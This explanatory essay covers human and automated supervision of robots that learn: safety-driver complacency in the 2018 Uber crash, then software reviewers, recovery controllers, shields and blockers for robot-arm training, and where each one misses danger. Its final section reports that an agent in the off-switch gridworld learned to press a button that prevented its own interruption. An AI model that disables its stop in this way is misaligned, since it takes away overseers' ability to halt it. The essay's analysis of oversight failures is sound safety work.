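Companies that test self-driving cars have employed safety drivers on a large scale to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and the automated system, and take over when necessary. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

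The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking by one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the driver take control. The driver looked away from the road six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck. Her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

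The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start braking. That is much longer than the 0.39 to 0.6 seconds people needed to detect and react to a road hazard after a single glance, in an experiment reported by MIT News. The veto failed because nobody was watching, so faster reactions would not have helped.

While the car was moving on public roads, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. The investigators ruled out fatigue. She had completed three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had recently received a performance award.

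The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing cause. The NTSB considered her distraction typical of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Uber recorded its drivers on camera, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that raises an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

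One crash cannot show how often safety drivers miss something. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Serious misses therefore appear rare, but calculating how reliably drivers intervene would also require knowing how often they needed to. A missed intervention usually leaves no record unless it ends in a crash. Counts of disengagements, which some robots use as a training signal, also omit missed interventions because they include only the times the driver acted.

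Researchers can use simulators to create situations in which a person needs to intervene. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 drivers supervised a simulated car that steered itself past slower traffic. In every automated trial, the car set a course that would hit a motorcycle unless the driver intervened, and the system gave no warning. Drivers felt less in control when the steering resisted them, which is a reason to make overriding effortless. But each trial lasted less than two minutes, and the researchers had told the drivers to expect dangerous mistakes. The test therefore shows how people handle failures they expect, whereas the Tempe driver had gone 19 minutes without having to respond to the system.

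### From the road to a robot arm

Much of the evidence from driving does not apply to a robot arm on a laboratory bench. If a car brakes for no reason, another car may hit it from behind, but an arm can usually pause over a table with little harm, so its supervisor can stop it when less sure that something is wrong. The arm also moves much more slowly, which makes a normal reaction delay less dangerous but gives little protection against a long lapse in attention. If the supervisor glances at a phone for five seconds, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 1.25 metres, enough to cross most workspaces.

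Early in training, the supervisor's job is very different from a safety driver's. The robot fails constantly, attempts may last only a few seconds, and someone often has to reset the objects by hand, all of which keeps a person involved. The jobs become more alike as the policy improves, and in the last half hour of training the supervisor has little to do except wait for a rare mistake. Training on most HIL-SERL tasks lasted at least an hour, far longer than the 15 minutes in which attention tends to decline, and on some tasks the operator was no longer intervening by the end.

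The people in these trials may also pay closer attention than employees hired to watch robot arms for whole shifts, particularly when they are researchers training their own robot.

A laboratory could measure the effect directly by adapting the method of George and colleagues. The experimenter would program the arm to start an apparently harmful movement at unannounced moments, with a mechanical barrier to prevent real damage, and count how many of these movements the supervisor stops. To resemble the end of training, the movements would have to occur about once an hour instead of once every two minutes.

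## Replacing some of the human's vigilance with automatic reviewers

A supervisor who waits an hour for one rare mistake may well miss it. Several research groups have therefore moved part of the watching to software. Some programs call a human only when the robot seems to need one, some take over the steering themselves, and some check proposed actions before the robot executes them.

How much of the supervisor's vigilance a program can replace depends on what it detects. A program that detects when a robot arm has stopped making progress saves the supervisor work, but it doesn't protect a person whose hand is in the arm's way.

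### Calling a human when the robot is stuck

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to call a human when they entered a state they could not leave by themselves. For example, an arm that has pushed a mug off the table cannot continue until someone puts the mug back. The human resets the scene and answers yes-or-no questions about whether the robot could still have recovered at particular moments.

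A stuck robot stays stuck until the reset, so every run consists of a recoverable part followed by an unrecoverable one. To find the boundary, the system asks whether the robot could still have recovered at the middle step. If it could, the boundary lies in the second half, and the system next asks about the middle of that half. About 15 answers are enough to label a run of 25,000 steps. In a simulated maze, 3,260 answers labelled 200,000 states.

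A classifier trained on the labels estimates the probability of recovery, and the robot calls for help when that estimate falls below 50%. The labels also change the Q-values, because the robot receives a reward slightly below the task's minimum in every unrecoverable state. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty reward is −0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an action that gets the robot stuck has a value of −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10, while one that avoids unrecoverable states has a value of at least 0.

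On two simulated object-handling tasks, the robots needed only 80 and 124 resets, or about one per 25,000 steps. But the robot calls for help only after a mistake, such as dropping a mug on the floor. In the maze, the agent moved at random after detecting that it was stuck, which gave the classifier more examples and sped up learning, but random movements would be a poor response to an accident with a real arm.

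A recoverable state can also be harmful. An arm that has hit someone can usually back away and continue its task, so this classifier would not call for help. Xie and colleagues also warn that if unrecoverable states first appear late in training, the classifier may misclassify them as recoverable and delay the call.

### Calling before the failure

In *MoE-DAgger*, Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to call the human earlier, using a real robot arm that pushed a cube along a shelf. The arm learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning. Its policy blends the outputs of five networks, one for each phase of the task: approach, alignment, push, withdrawal and return.

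A policy that spreads its weight over several networks may be confused, but it also does this briefly during every normal transition between phases. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out the weights are, is the same whether the policy puts 47.5% on approach and 47.5% on alignment, which suggests a normal transition, or 47.5% on approach and 47.5% on return, which suggests a problem.

The rule therefore allows a mixture of neighbouring phases for up to 1.5 seconds. It calls the human if high entropy persists outside such a transition, if the transition takes too long, or if the policy keeps returning to an earlier phase. The robot then holds its position until the human takes over.

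After retraining on about two minutes of corrections per task, the robot succeeded in 84% of attempts on the lower shelf and 78% on the upper one. With a rule that used entropy but ignored the phases, it succeeded in 62% and 52%. When a human decided when to step in, it succeeded in 72% and 68%. Each shelf had 50 attempts, so the program's lead over the human could be due to chance.

Choosing useful moments for teaching is easier than catching every failure. Heo and colleagues replayed 100 recorded runs in which nobody had intervened, including 65 failures. In 46 of those 65, the rule first triggered a call for help when help might have prevented the failure. When they lowered the threshold until the rule triggered a call in every run, including the successful ones, the first call was timely in 29 of the 30 runs where the robot hit something or never touched the cube. Most of the failures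 it still missed were pushes that stopped short.

A program that lets the supervisor look away must meet a harder condition. It must not miss a new kind of danger, as Saunders and colleagues stated for their Atari games. Engineers can train a detector on dangers they know about, but a new danger must look unfamiliar to the program for it to be caught, and a neural network can respond confidently to something it has never seen. Heo and colleagues note that their entropy measure may stay low even when the policy's predicted actions disagree strongly. If the program then fails to call the supervisor, nobody is watching to correct the error.

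### When asking for help can be enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied this condition mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, an agent either chooses its own action or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. The agent's overall chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step. If every step is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps is only about 1 in 22,000. A low average error rate is therefore not enough, and the total risk has to approach zero.

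They first show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. This holds although they assume that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations.

Under that assumption, called local generalisation, copying the mentor's action from a different situation reduces the agent's safety by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant. For example, if L is 0.02 per centimetre and the closest situation in which the agent has seen the mentor act is 3 centimetres away, copying what the mentor did raises the risk of catastrophe by at most 6 percentage points. The agent therefore has more reason to ask the mentor when the closest example is further away.

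The positive result adds a second assumption, that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of rules simple enough to learn. One version requires the family to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is roughly the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. Another allows a broader class of rules but requires situations that aren't too concentrated in a few places. Under either version, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero over time, as does the rate at which it asks the mentor for help. The agent never has to observe how risky its own actions were.

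The assumption about similarity is hard to satisfy for a robot with a camera. Two images of a table may differ by only a few pixels, and those pixels may be a child's fingers at the edge. If the robot's measure of distance treats the two images as nearly the same, the robot will copy the action that was safe without the fingers and will not ask. The theorem requires a description of the world in which situations that need different actions are far apart, but does not provide one.

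The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so a mentor who overlooks a hazard passes that error on to the agent. The mentor in the model always answers before the action runs, which a person supervising a moving arm often cannot do.

### Taking over when progress stalls

Supervisors do much of their steering during training for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL*, for example, participants took over from stalled robots. *UniIntervene*, published in June 2026, automates this kind of intervention.

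The system estimates progress, V, on a scale from 0 to 1, using a network trained on successful and failed attempts. It then compares recent progress with an expected rate:

risk = (1 − V) × sum of (expected progress − actual progress) over recent steps

Older steps count for less. Suppose the robot should gain 0.02 per step but has gained nothing for ten steps. Ignoring the discount, the shortfall adds up to 0.2, so the risk is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 if V is 0.3, but only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 if V is 0.9. The system therefore responds to a long stall early in the task and leaves the robot alone during slow, careful work near the end. A single bad-looking moment, such as a memory card touching the rim of its slot, has little effect on the sum.

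A second network learns to predict this risk. When the prediction crosses a threshold, the system searches a memory of earlier interventions for the situation most like the current one. Each entry includes a better state that the robot reached later in the same run. A recovery policy, trained by imitation, then steers the robot towards that state.

With this system added to HIL-SERL, the share of training steps under human control fell by 57%, from 34.3% to 14.6%, and it fell on all five tasks. Successes rose from 81 to 88 out of 100 test attempts, a difference that could be due to chance.

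This system can miss dangerous behaviour when the robot hasn't stalled. If an arm crushes a cable while moving smoothly towards its goal, estimated progress keeps rising and nothing triggers a takeover. *UniIntervene* leaves rare and unsafe failures to the human, and its recovery is less reliable when the memory contains nothing similar. *UniIntervene* argues for automation because slow, unproductive exploration takes up more of supervisors' time than catastrophic failures do.

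### Rules drawn from human interventions

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, removed human steering from training altogether. They first studied HIL-SERL and found that people had stepped in when the arm oscillated around one spot, when bad Q-values sent it away from its target, and when it was about to hit or get caught on an obstacle. Their system, AutoSERL, handles these cases with rules based on a single demonstration.

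One rule compares the gripper's position with a section of the demonstrated path, and this section moves forward along the path over time. If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point on the section and that point lies ahead, the system moves the gripper to within 5 millimetres of it. Another rule detects when the arm is near the object and has advanced less than 5 millimetres along the path in 20 steps. The system then returns the arm to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

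AutoSERL reached 50 successes in 50 attempts on all six tasks after 8 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL took 6 to 70 minutes to reach the same result and was faster on only one task. These comparisons used the same starting positions every time, which suits a method built around one path. In a separate test on the plug task, where the start varied by up to 3 centimetres, AutoSERL still did better than training without interventions. It still needed a person, because the reward came from manual labels.

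The rules mostly replace human judgement about wasted effort. They protect against an obstacle only because the demonstrator kept clear of it. They use the gripper's position, so they do not respond to a hand that enters the workspace later.

AutoSERL also turns the interventions off permanently once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten of them. When the researchers left them on throughout the drawer task, success peaked and then declined, partly because the policy began relying on the corrections. Withdrawing help may improve learning, but a safeguard against harm has to stay on while the robot explores.

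### Learning when to hand back control

The October 2026 successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns when to help while the robot's policy is still improving. A scheduler chooses between the learned policy, a controller that moves the arm towards a successful demonstration, and a task-specific program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. The scheduler estimates a Q-value for each option and incurs a small penalty for choosing either form of help.

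A scheduler like this could keep choosing reliable help and never test whether the policy has improved. The system therefore sets aside periods in which the policy must act without automated help. Later periods become longer if the robot makes enough progress and stays close to the demonstrated path, and shorter if it strays too far or triggers a safety stop. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% while its success rate rose from 0% to 88%.

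| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Human control almost disappeared, but humans and automatic controllers together still controlled 56% of training steps, with the automatic controllers handling nearly all of those. Without the task-specific program, success on the two tasks tested fell to zero. The approach therefore replaces an operator's steering with software that can already do much of the job.

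AutoSERL did worse here than in its own trials. In one attempt to move the ring, the gripper closed without grasping it. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path but did not reopen the gripper, so the robot carried on without the ring. The human baseline, HIL-SERL, also varied, needing human control for 30.5% of steps when wiping a whiteboard in the June trials and 63.1% in the October trials. Both sets of trials came from the same laboratory and used the same type of arm. The percentage reduction in human control therefore depends heavily on how much the human steered in the baseline.

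### Reviewing a preview of the robot's plan

A recovery controller acts after the robot has started to go wrong. *PACT-WAM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to review planned motion before the robot carries it out. This system is different from PACT, which corrects the credit for human rescues.

PACT-WAM generates 16 actions together with a predicted image of the scene after each one. GPT-5.5, a model that interprets images and text, then receives four requests at once, covering the first 4, 8, 12 and 16 actions. It labels each stretch "approve", "reject" or "unknown", based on whether the predicted images show progress, collisions, an unstable grip or other visible failures. If the label is "reject" or "unknown", it also gives the earliest point at which the plan should stop.

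The robot executes the longest approved stretch of actions that ends before the earliest step the model flags. Suppose the model approves the first 4 and the first 8 actions, returns "unknown" for the first 12 and flags step 12, and rejects the first 16 but flags step 8 as the problem. The robot executes only the first 4 actions and plans again.

An "unknown" therefore blocks motion just as a rejection does. If the review approves no part of the plan, the system generates another, up to three more times. After four failures, the episode ends and counts as unsuccessful. If an answer is missing because of a technical fault, the robot does not move.

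On a real two-armed robot, the review raised success from 117 to 130 of 150 attempts. The gain was much smaller on a simulated benchmark with randomised scenes, from 91.9% to 92.8%. Replanning after every six actions without any review reached 92.4% on that benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from replanning more often.

The researchers also measured the reviewer's error rates on about 5,000 simulated plans. It let through 12% of the stretches that failed and blocked 9% of those that were fine. With only the current image and no prediction as input, these rates rose to 24% and 16%. People missed a similar share of the weak robot's failures in the shape-placing experiment, although the tasks and definitions of failure differed.

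Generating one plan takes 1.1 seconds, and the robot must also wait for the review, whose duration PACT-WAM does not report. This delay is acceptable for an arm that can pause over a table.

Unlike a detector of stalled progress, this reviewer checks for visible danger as well as wasted effort. But it relies on predicted images, and if they leave out a person who is about to reach across the table, it cannot detect the danger. It also sees only every fourth predicted image, so it can miss a brief collision between two of them. The trials used a policy that had already learned from demonstrations, so they do not show what would happen if a policy kept learning from the reviewer's vetoes.

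### Shields and blockers that look ahead

A formal shield checks actions against a model of the world instead of predicted images, and its decisions are guaranteed to be correct only where that model is accurate. For example, Alshiekh and colleagues' water-tank shield lets the inlet valve open at 93 litres. If a worn valve let in 3 litres a second instead of 2, the 100-litre tank could receive 9 litres and overflow before the valve was allowed to close, even though the shield had approved every action.

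A shield replaces human judgement about danger while the robot operates, but people still have to make those judgements beforehand, when they write the rules and the model. Xie and colleagues point out that methods that hand control to a backup policy near unsafe states assume a safety label is available for every state the robot visits. That assumption is realistic for the water level in a tank, but much less so for a kitchen.

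A robot can also learn its model from experience. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues did this in two small grid worlds, one with fire and one surrounded by water. After 50 episodes of random exploration, a planner used the learned model to predict the results of many random action sequences. It executed the first action of the best sequence and then planned again. A human blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps, and a blocker trained on those vetoes then took over. The planner's successful runs later served as a starting point for an ordinary policy-gradient agent.

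| Training method | Catastrophes in the fire grid | Catastrophes on the island |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient only | 162 | 188 |
| Policy gradient with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planner first | 49 | 100 |
| Planner first, with blocker | 7 | 22 |

On the island, the blocker was of little use to an agent that began without a planner. The blocker's training data may be part of the reason. After 1,000 labelled steps, a blocker trained on the planner's behaviour was right 89% of the time, compared with 78% for one trained on the policy-gradient agent's behaviour.

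The better blocker also caught every dangerous action in a separate test, but 22 catastrophes still occurred during training. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that a blocker probably won't handle every state, especially states the agent has never visited. The first Atari blocker for Road Runner failed in the same way.

In this design, the planner looks several steps ahead, but the blocker judges one action at a time. WHIRL's takeover predictor also looks only one step ahead. A blocker that simulated the next 20 steps could veto an action that is harmless now but leaves a heavy robot unable to stop in time. But its prediction errors would add up. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, all 20 are right only 82% of the time. A learned model is also likely to be least accurate around accidents, because a well-supervised robot has had so few of them.

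### A stop that does not depend on the reviewer

Any of these programs can fail, so a person needs to be able to pause, redirect or stop the robot without the policy or the reviewer being able to block it. *UniIntervene* uses the same estimate of progress to help trigger the takeover and select the state to return to. If the estimate is wrong, both can fail at once, and so could a stop that relied on it. A policy can also learn to disable a stop. In the off-switch gridworld, a policy-gradient agent learned to press the button that prevented its own interruption.

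| Method | What the program judges | Human stop |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Whether the robot can still recover | None described, tested only in simulation |
| Heo and colleagues | Whether the policy is confused | Operator stop, separate from the calls for help |
| *UniIntervene* | Wasted effort | Human can still take over |
| AutoSERL | Mostly wasted effort | None described |
| *UniIntervene++* | Wasted effort | Safety override outside the scheduler |
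| PACT-WAM | Visible danger and wasted effort | None described |
| Formal shield | Danger, as its rules define it | Has to be added separately |
| Prakash and colleagues | Danger | Human hands over to the blocker |

Even where the override is separate, its effects can enter the training data. *UniIntervene++* stores the steps a human takes during an override in the same place as the demonstrations. If the operator jerks the arm away from someone's hand, the learning algorithm treats that movement as an example of how to do the task.

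A separate stop is also useful only if someone is ready to press it. At an intervention rate of 0.77%, a person would steer for about 28 seconds in an hour of training. The rate doesn't count the rest of the hour, when that person still has to watch for danger. The recovery software now handles the routine failures that used to keep the supervisor busy, leaving the rare, serious ones, which people are more likely to miss. A laboratory could measure this effect by running the test with staged harmful movements twice, first with the recovery software on and then with it off.
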